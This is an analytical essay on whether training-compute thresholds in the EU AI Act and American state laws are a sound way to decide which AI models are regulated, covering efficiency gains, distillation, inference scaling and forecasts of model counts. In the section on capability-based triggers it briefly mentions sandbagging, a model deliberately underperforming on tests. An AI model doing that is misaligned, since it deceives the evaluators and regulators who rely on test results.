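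Hooker thinks compute fails on both counts. The best small models on a public leaderboard, with fewer than 13 billion parameters, roughly doubled their average score in two years, from 39 to 77 percent. Scaling laws predict only loss, and they often rest on data from fewer than 100 models. The executive order also set a lower reporting threshold for biological models, at 10^23 operations. Developers soon trained a protein model with six times that many, yet Hooker saw no sign that it was much riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data.

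Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood what the thresholds were for and how existing laws used them. A first filter only has to pick out the models worth testing, not predict when a model will become able to design a pathogen. Transformer's opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that although small models sometimes beat larger ones, the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Many of Hooker's comparisons are compatible with this. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, beat the much larger Falcon 180B from 2023, but Falcon was already behind GPT-4 when it came out, even though it was a leading open model. The comparison shows that a given level of ability takes less compute to reach over time, not that new dangerous abilities appear first in small models.

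The reply is convincing for the first model to acquire a dangerous ability, but it does not deal with later models that acquire it with less compute. Tests can show that a model above the threshold is harmless, but nobody is required to test a dangerous model below it, so the mistake may stay hidden until something goes wrong. The filter argument therefore works only if the law has another way to cover such models, such as the Commission's power to designate a model, and the American state laws have none.

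One of Heim and Koessler's forecasts has also held up poorly. In 2024 they expected that improvements made after the main training run would not let a model skip several generations of compute, and that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that its small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that a better-chosen threshold would not solve the problem, because such a model's abilities depend partly on how much compute a user spends on each answer. A threshold that counted this compute would apply to a way of using the model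 rather than to the model itself.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures. The EU's poverty line is similarly relative, set at 60 percent of median income. Such a threshold would stay up to date longer than a fixed number, but it would lose the early warning and certainty that made compute attractive. A developer could not know before training whether its model would be in the top tenth, because that would depend on what its competitors built. If the index included test results, nobody could calculate it until the model existed.

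The two sides disagree less about the science than their tone suggests. Heim and Koessler cite Hooker when they call compute a crude proxy. They differ with Hooker on whether lawmakers will attach only light duties to a compute threshold, and on whether anyone will correct it. Hooker warns that policy is "often hard to change" once it exists. California's law supports Heim and Koessler on the first question, since it mostly requires companies to publish and report, but it supports Hooker on the second. The EU's threshold is easier to change, but companies above it must reduce risks and secure their models as well as report. Heim and Koessler hope that the EU's code of practice, which spells out these duties, will scale them to test results.

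### Other ways to decide who is covered

The most direct trigger would be the dangerous ability itself, but testing for it cannot start until the model is at least partly trained. It is also much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one, because a failed test may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly or that it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

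Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. A compute threshold reverses this incentive if the law lets companies argue for an exemption, because a company that is already covered can gain from testing its model and finding it harmless. The EU Act gives companies a reason to test models above 10^25 and a reason not to test those below it.

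Another candidate, effective compute, adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. It would solve much of the problem of small models that match older large ones, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure it, and calculating it requires knowing the finished model's performance and details of the training method that companies want to keep secret.

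Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Their main reason is that frontier companies change more slowly than frontier models, so legislators would need to revise the threshold less often. They also point to dangers that are not tied to any one model, such as a spy stealing a valuable algorithm, an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems, or a developer running hundreds of small models together. Financial regulators already largely take this approach because a bank can sell the same product safely one day and dangerously the next.

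A spending test would apply before a company trained anything, and it would have covered o1-mini because of its maker's spending. It would miss a dangerous model from a small company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this to spare start-ups and to concentrate scarce government expertise on what they estimate are five to ten American firms. The dollar figure would make the test look more certain than it is, because companies and regulators would argue over which spending counts. The sample definition covers research aimed at models whose adaptability or reasoning is comparable to a typical person's, and that standard is itself open to interpretation.

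California's SB 53 already combines the two approaches, but it classifies companies by revenue, which is a poor substitute for research spending. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had no revenue yet would have only the lighter duties under SB 53, whereas it would have the full duties under Ball and Ramakrishnan's test.

Meyers and colleagues criticize the compute threshold for departing from technological neutrality, a long-standing principle of EU lawmaking. The principle can mean that the law should treat technologies that do the same job alike, that it should stay applicable as technology changes, or that it should leave companies free to choose their own methods. A threshold on training compute conflicts with all three to some degree. Developers of two equally capable models can have different duties because one model took more operations to train, and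 companies have a reason to choose training methods that use fewer operations.

EU telecoms law shows that technology-neutral wording can also become outdated. In 2002 the EU defined communications services as those that mainly convey signals over networks, without naming any technology. Internet calling services such as Skype did the same job as a telephone but mostly fell outside the definition because they ran on other companies' networks. The unequal treatment caused constant complaints until a 2018 directive removed it. The drafters had assumed that the company providing a communications service would also carry its signals.

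Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a simple alternative that is neutral, easy to measure and hard to manipulate. It plausibly tracks harms that grow with use, such as errors that many people rely on, but other harms can occur before a model has many users. A stolen model, or one that its developer uses only internally, may do great damage with very few. Meyers and colleagues concede that the compute threshold was useful at the start because it let the Commission draw up a first list of models without a long argument over criteria, but they expect it to matter less as the AI Office gains experience. Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of the research project, though Meyers and colleagues write in a personal capacity.

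### A break-even calculation

A simple numerical model shows what the choice between legislating early and waiting depends on. All its numbers are invented, and it leaves out a great deal.

Suppose that waiting for better science would delay the law by w years, and that the early law would bring a benefit b in each of those years. The early law's threshold fits worse over time, causing harm m in the first year, 2m in the second, 3m in the third, and so on. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls this problem governance misspecification, meaning that a rule relies on a proxy that does not serve its purpose. At the end of each year, lawmakers repair the threshold with probability p, which ends the misfit permanently.

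The law still has its original threshold in year k if lawmakers have failed to repair it k − 1 times, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1). The expected total cost of the misfit is therefore

m · [1 + 2(1 − p) + 3(1 − p)² + …] = m/p²

Acting early is better if b·w > m/p², or equivalently if p > √(m/(b·w)). With b = 10, w = 3 and m = 1, acting early gains 30, and the break-even value of p is √(1/30), or about 0.18. At that value, lawmakers would take about five and a half years on average to repair the threshold.

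| Yearly chance of repair (p) | Average wait | Expected misfit cost | Gain from acting early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 years | 4 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 16 | 30 |
| 0.20 | 5 years | 25 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 100 | 30 |

In this model, doubling a threshold's initial error, m, doubles the damage, while halving its chance of being repaired in any year, p, quadruples the damage because p is squared.

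A deadline also helps more than the average wait suggests. If lawmakers always repaired the threshold after five years, the total misfit would be 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. With a one-in-five chance of repair each year, the average wait is also five years, but the expected total is 25 because the law occasionally goes unrepaired for a decade or more. Neither the EU Act nor the American state laws set a deadline for changing the threshold.

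The model leaves out some considerations that favor acting early. It assumes that a law passed after waiting fits perfectly and never ages, although a threshold chosen in 2026 would also go out of date. It also omits ways to correct individual cases without changing the threshold, such as the Commission's power to designate an AI model. Including them would make m smaller.

Others favor waiting. The benefit b counts only once officials can use the law, and the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. If only one of the three years brought any benefit, the break-even value of p would rise to about 0.32. Repairing the law may also take more than changing a number. Carey gives the example of EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which lawmakers designed to let small fish escape. Scientists later questioned this approach because catching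 the largest fish removes the stock that would breed large ones. Changing the mesh size within that scheme would not have answered their objection. Similarly, the Commission can easily change the 10^25 threshold but may not be able to replace compute as the criterion, so p is lower for this deeper kind of repair.

The assumption that a poorly fitting threshold does steadily more harm over time is also only a convenient one. Officials might stop enforcing a useless threshold, so that the harm levels off, or a single dangerous model below the threshold might do more harm than all the earlier years combined. The benefit is equally uncertain, since it may be mostly a small chance of preventing a disaster.

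The early law's effect on the later one is the hardest thing to quantify. Companies' reports under an early law give officials evidence and experience, which raises p by making a better law more likely. But legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem, and companies that have organized their compliance around a threshold may resist a new one, which would lower p. Near the break-even point, a modest change in p is enough to decide whether legislating early is better than waiting. If p rises from 0.18 to 0.25, the expected cost of the misfit falls from about 31 to 16, and if p drops to 0.12, the cost more than doubles to 69.

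## How much capability a fixed amount of compute buys

A fixed threshold misses more models every year if developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less compute. Estimates of this improvement range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, which would compound over three years to a factor of about 27 or about 216,000. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "algorithmic efficiency" to mean different things.

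### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

In the direct method, a researcher picks a fixed test score, lists the models that reached it with their dates and training compute, and tracks the least compute used to reach it over time. If that was 8 units in 2022 and 2 units in 2024, efficiency doubled every year.

Few models land on exactly the same score, so many studies fit a curve to all the results at once. They add one term to the scaling law for loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text:

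L ≈ L₀ + a · (E · C)^(−b)

C is still training compute. E is algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 in a chosen starting year. If E has risen to 3, a developer needs a third of the FLOP to reach the same loss. With L and C for many models from different years, the researcher can look for the growth rate of E that best fits the results.

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a scaling law to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. The law relates a model's loss to its number of parameters and the amount of text it was trained on, and they allowed each parameter and each word to contribute more in later years. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

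A halving time of h months means efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year. Eight months gives 2.8, which people usually round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. An earlier study of image recognition used a similar method and found a halving time of nine months. The agreement is reassuring, but the interval widens as the gains compound, and after three years it runs from a 6-fold saving in compute to an almost 150-fold one.

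### Why newer estimates run higher

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. The low estimate is from Ho and colleagues. The high one is from a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher of how much compute later developers need to match a score that a leading company has already reached.

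Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, while Scher compared finished models by their scores on capability tests. A finished model has also gone through post-training, which teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions, and it may reason at length before it answers. In Scher's comparison, any resulting gain in score looks like a reduction in the training compute needed, even if it requires more inference compute for every question.

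Followers also have an easier job than leaders because they know the goal is reachable, can read what others have published, and can train on a stronger model's outputs. So the cost of matching GPT-4 can fall much faster than the leading companies' own methods improve. The followers' rate matters to an official worried about dangerous abilities spreading to small developers. An official worried about the next leading model falling under the threshold needs the leaders' rate, which is probably much closer to 3 than to 60.

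Estimates of annual efficiency gains are noisier over short intervals. If a wasteful training run is the first to reach a score and an efficient one matches it six months later with a tenth of the compute, the estimated gain is 100-fold per year, although most of the difference may be due to the first company's waste.

The size of the run matters as well. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every pairing of one year's published methods with one year's public training data from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. The measurements are noisy because they rest on test scores, but the rate is clearly lower than Ho and colleagues'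 central estimate.

One likely reason is that some improvements give most of their benefit only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word. It might save 10 percent of the compute at 10^20 FLOP and be four times as efficient at 10^25. Small experiments would then understate the gains at the scale where compute thresholds apply.

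Small experiments can also show high rates of improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed target as fast as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes after 82 improvements. That is a 33-fold speedup in about two years, or nearly sixfold a year. But the volunteers were optimizing for one known target, and they measured time, which can fall without saving any FLOP if a program makes better use of the chip.

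### What the rates imply after three years

Suppose a capability took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If efficiency improves by a factor g every year, the same capability takes 10^25/g³ FLOP in December 2026. The table compares three rates and converts the results into time on Nvidia A100 chips running at their rated speed.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed in December 2026 | Chips and time |
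|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.7×10^23 | 1,000 chips for two weeks |
| 10x | 10^22 | One chip for a year |
| 60x | 4.6×10^19 | One chip for less than two days |

All of these rows are extrapolations, and the last, at sixtyfold, is not believable. Patel and Han's largest runs used about a fifth as much compute as that, and they tested the resulting models on relatively easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. A sixtyfold rate may describe the year after a leading company sets a record, but compounding it for three years is unjustified. The tenfold row is doubtful for the same reason, although gains from post-training make it less implausible. The threefold row continues a trend that Ho and colleagues measured only up to 2023.

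Even a threefold annual gain makes 10^25 a poor guide to what a model can do. To keep covering the same capability, the Commission would have had to lower the threshold about 27-fold by now. Barnett points out that if this trend continued until a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model, governing AI through compute would no longer be feasible.

But a capability matters to the law only if it is dangerous, and the best models of 2023 turned out to be fairly harmless. Exempting equally capable models from the EU's stricter duties therefore does little harm. The harm would be greater if a more dangerous capability later took so little compute to develop that models with it also fell below the threshold.

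### Models that came in under 10^25

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided the best-known example in December 2024 with its model DeepSeek-V3. Outsiders can estimate its training compute because DeepSeek published the model's size and the amount of data. Processing one token, a word or part of a word, takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That gives a rule of thumb:

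C ≈ 6 × parameters in use × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, its training took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. On many tests V3 was about as good as GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model.

The original GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier and was trained with an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP. V3 used about a sixth of that compute, a gain of 2.9 times a year. V3 was also the better model, so the true rate was somewhat higher. This is only one pair of models, but the result is much closer to the historical estimate than to sixtyfold.

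In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, made by further training V3 to reason step by step. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek later reported that the chip time for this further training cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the $5.6 million it reported for V3's main run. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments. Other developers achieved similar results. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published its model Kimi K2 in July 2025, and the same rule gives about 3×10^24 FLOP for its main run.

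The companies with the strongest models publish much less, so outsiders have to estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At the chips' rated speed, that would be about 6.4×10^25 FLOP, so the usual estimate of 2.1×10^25 assumes they averaged only a third of that speed. Even for GPT-4, one of the better-documented cases, an error of a factor of two in that assumption would put the model either at the EU threshold or at about four times it.

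The most informative public figure for the strongest models of late 2026 comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less. A model that took 5×10^25 FLOP would fit that description and still be five times above the EU's 10^25 threshold, and "most" may leave out the largest model. So the disclosure does not establish that any leading model is below 10^25, though it makes it plausible that some good smaller ones are.

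It matters more for the American state laws. Most of a leading company's new models in 2026 fell below the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations and so did not count as frontier models, unless the statutory counting method gives a higher total than Anthropic's. The company itself is still covered as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold.

### The 2026 speed-up in pretraining

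Nearly all these figures concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. The measure is log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of the training data. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and right would score 0, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-4 was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

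GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. According to Pachocki, models that scored below 0.8 developed new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one that scored about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems.

The loss fell slowly for years and then quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the 13 models for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit. Under a scaling law with steadily growing compute, the decline would be expected to slow, because each tenfold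 increase in compute removes the same share of a shrinking remainder.

OpenAI attributes most of the drop to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a less dramatic explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. Anthropic's record gives this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

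thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. It also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which by itself can shift the score. thezvi doubts that an artifact explains the drop.

The available evidence doesn't show how quickly a compute threshold is becoming outdated. OpenAI may have reached the lower loss with larger training runs, which would put its new models further above the threshold, or with better methods, which would eventually let others reach the same loss with less compute. Separating these effects requires knowing how much compute each model used, which OpenAI did not publish, and the loss floor L₀, which OpenAI says it does not know.

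### What loss leaves out

OpenAI's measure, which is based on loss, shows very little progress between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model attempts many problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers.

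Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. IT之家 gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly equal losses but differ widely in ability. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was stronger. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical losses, while their index rose from 130 to 140.

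In 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite direction, as OpenAI's loss dropped sharply but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own showed a break at the time. Three METR researchers suggest, according to Techkoll, that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, a skill that can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's earlier models improved mostly in that skill and the later ones mostly in prediction, overall capability could have grown smoothly. METR calls this a possible explanation and says the researchers' note had less review than its regular reports.

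Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, which, unlike a FLOP count, would reflect better algorithms. But companies train on different data and split text differently, so their loss figures are rarely comparable. Microsoft could show that its MAI-2 base model's loss of 0.819 was close to that of a recent OpenAI model only because OpenAI allowed it to use the same test data and split text in the same way. Kaplan also expects companies to find ways to manipulate their loss figures once a limit depends on them. Loss is also less practical for legislators because nobody knows it for certain until pretraining ends, whereas a company can calculate FLOP in advance.

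### Capability from other sources

Reinforcement learning weakened the link between training compute and capability most when it was new and used little compute. R1 is the clearest case, with a large gain in reasoning for a small fraction of the compute used in its original training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which rely on reinforcement learning and long answers.

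*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. It attributes both changes to the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, also found that the pace had roughly doubled, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, but thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase.

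California's law counts the FLOP used in reinforcement learning, so as companies put more compute into this stage, part of the gain in capability will again be reflected in the legal total. Gains from better research ideas don't add to that total.

Distillation hides the source of a model's ability more thoroughly. A smaller model, the student, trains on unusually clean and relevant text, such as worked solutions from a stronger model, the teacher. The student's training compute does not include the compute that went into the teacher. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, to train older open models from other companies. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on the same mathematics competition, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini.

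If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would have taken about 8×10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train V3. The student model's original developer had already trained it to process and generate text, so the whole chain used more compute than that. Whether any of it counts toward a legal threshold depends on how the law defines training.

Distillation needs a teacher model that already has the capability. It can spread a dangerous capability to models trained with little compute, but it is much less likely to produce a capability that no large model had first.

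Inference compute can add ability after training has ended. The simplest way is to let the model try repeatedly. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a hard programming problem 5 percent of the time has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. This takes 50 times as much compute and works only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Success is much easier to check when breaking into a test server than when designing a drug, so extra inference improves some dangerous abilities more than others. Reasoning models get a similar benefit within one long answer by trying an approach, finding an error and starting again.

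Ansari gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately takes only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute while answering. On those numbers, two models with the same ability could fall on opposite sides of every threshold now in force. Software around a model can also make it more capable by giving it tools, a memory and a loop in which to check its own work. The people who write that software may have no connection to the company that trained the model.

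Barnett notes that if a dangerous level of performance requires a great deal of inference, only the owners of large computing clusters can reach it, and those clusters are comparatively easy to monitor. This offers some protection, but the EU and state thresholds count only training compute, so the clusters would have to be monitored under another law.

### Why the largest models may stay above the line

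Defenders of thresholds reply that developers do not usually use efficiency gains to cut spending. A company that can match last year's model for a third of the cost has more reason to spend the same budget or more on a better model, because its rivals will. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites Epoch's estimate that frontier training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives nearly the same pace, with compute doubling about every six months and rising 350-million-fold over 13 years. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, and the most capable models move further above a fixed threshold even though each FLOP achieves more.

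Growth in training compute has paused before. Each earlier GPT generation took about 100 times the compute of the one before. At that rate GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, but according to Epoch estimates that Transformer reported, it took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A 10^27 FLOP run would have occupied at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and the company needed them for experiments and for serving its users. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to resume the trend, and the 2026 loss record suggests that OpenAI started scaling up again.

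So the reply holds fairly well for the EU's 10^25 and less well for 10^26, given Kaplan's figure for most of the 2026 Claude models. It also concerns only the first model with a new ability. How long others then need to bring the ability below the threshold is a matter of arithmetic. If the first model took C₁ FLOP, the threshold is T and efficiency grows by a factor g a year, the delay in years is

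log(C₁/T) / log(g)

For the EU's threshold of 10^25, that gives the following delays, all extrapolations:

| Compute of the first model | At 3x a year | At 10x a year | At 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 10^27 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |

During this time, officials can learn from the large model what small ones will soon be able to do, so the threshold is useful even if it never covers a small model. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommended, would shorten this period by one step in the table. At the historical rate, a capability that first appeared at 10^27 FLOP would become achievable below the threshold in about two years instead of four, and one that first appeared below 10^26 would have been below the threshold from the start.

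The delay estimates also assume that efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate. OpenAI says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, and Pachocki thinks a sudden rush of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. A sudden tenfold gain in efficiency that spread to other developers would shorten every delay in the threefold column by 2.1 years, which would eliminate the delay for a model that began at 10^26.

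## How many models a fixed threshold captures

As budgets grow, ordinary models cross a fixed threshold, while better methods let capable models stay below it. The researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning count two well-known AI models above the older threshold of 10^23 FLOP in 2020. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed it, 156 of them well known, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

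The EU's 10^25 threshold started with a similar number of models above it, four at the end of 2023 by Kumar and Manning's count. That number should grow more slowly than the number above 10^23, because larger training runs cost more. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a 10^25 run costs about $7 million in chip rental, while a 10^23 run costs about $70,000, which many university groups can afford.

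### Dividing up the world's computing power

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published in April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast the rise in the number of models above fixed thresholds. They began with the total computing power used for AI worldwide. From known training runs between 2017 and 2023, they estimated that it grows 6.3-fold a year, and from a forecast of chip supply and use, 3.4-fold. They gave the second estimate three times as much weight and arrived at 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40 percent of this computing power goes to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. Companies use the rest for experiments and for running their models.

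Next they had to guess what share of a year's training compute goes to the largest single run. GPT-3 took 46 percent of the 2020 total in their data, and Google's Minerva took 15 percent of the 2022 total. They let the share vary between 5 and 50 percent.

Finally, Kumar and Manning divided the compute among models of different sizes. In past data, each group of models ten times as large as the last received about ten times as much compute in total. The largest run of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5×10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it used 90 percent of that year's training compute, and the next group down used about 9 percent. They filled each group with randomly drawn models until its compute ran out, counted the models above each threshold, and repeated this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

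If models ten times as large get ten times the compute, each group contains roughly the same number of models. That gives a shortcut, which Kumar and Manning do not use but which comes close to their results. Let M be the largest training run of the year, s its share of all training compute, and T the threshold. The number of new models above the threshold that year is then about

N ≈ (2.3/s) · log₁₀(M/T)

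where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. In 2023, M was 5×10^25 and s was 37 percent, so for the EU's threshold N comes to 6.2 × 0.7, or about four, which is how many there were.

The formula also explains why the count accelerates. If M grows about fourfold a year, the logarithm rises by 0.6 every year, so the number of new models above the threshold rises by a fixed amount each year. That amount is about nine if s is 16 percent, roughly the middle of Kumar and Manning's range on a logarithmic scale. Their median forecasts imply 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following three years.

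The table gives their medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first two result columns are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
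| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above 10^26 FLOP reaches a given total about two years after the number above 10^25 FLOP does. Raising the EU's threshold tenfold, as some have proposed, would therefore delay growth in the number of covered models by about two years.

Kumar and Manning checked the method by applying it to 2020 through 2023, and every actual count fell inside their 90 percent intervals. This is a weak test, because they had taken many of the inputs from the same years, and some counts only just fit. In 2021, nine models were above 10^23, while the method gave a median of 13 and an interval of 8 to 27. The 2024 result is somewhat better evidence, since the method gave 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had supplied the size of that year's largest model themselves.

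### The models behind the count

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that its researchers believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. That fits Kumar and Manning's median estimate of 45 for the end of that year. Twelve developers trained the 33 models, with OpenAI (eight), Google (six) and Anthropic (five) training more than half.

The total of 33 models is uncertain because few companies publish their training compute. Epoch's researchers often infer it from test scores, using a curve that they fit to models whose compute is known. When they tested this method on such models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9×10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5×10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate, and six more are between 1.0 and 1.2×10^25. One of those six is Inflection-2.5. Its developer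 said that it took 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4×10^24, but Epoch's researchers put it at 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that used that much. They also listed 22 models that they thought were below the threshold but could not rule out.

Some of the 33 may also fall outside the Act. Three are video generators, and Kumar and Manning doubt whether the EU would treat those as general-purpose models. Chinese companies trained four others, which the Act covers only if they are available in the EU. But companies that substantially modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own, and neither Epoch's list nor Kumar and Manning's forecast includes them.

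Both depend on Epoch's database of "notable" models. A model qualifies if it is highly cited, cost over $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users, set a new record on a recognized test, or is historically important. Nearly every model close to the frontier meets one of these conditions, but smaller models often do not, so the database covers a smaller share of the models above a threshold as that threshold falls behind the largest training runs. Epoch's researchers think the true number of models two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier could be four times their projection or more. The database also omits models that companies use only internally and never announce.

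### Forecasts from 25 models to 2,007

In May 2025, Epoch's researchers made their own projection, which assumed that spending on hardware for the largest training run would roughly triple each year until it reached $200 billion in 2030. They calculated the size of that run from chip prices and training time, and assumed that the sizes of each year's other models would be distributed below it as in past years. They projected about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

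They also estimated the count under two extreme scenarios. If investment leveled off and only about three models a year came close to the largest, about 10 models would exceed 10^26 by 2027. If investors spent heavily and many more developers competed at the top, 80 would. Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for the end of 2026 is close to Epoch's 30, but both groups extrapolated from the same database, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

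A study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, which also used Epoch's data, gave a far wider range. Its projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 total models above 10^25. The low end was wrong almost immediately, since Epoch had already found 33. The high end seems implausible next to Kumar and Manning's 119, but hardware limits do not rule it out.

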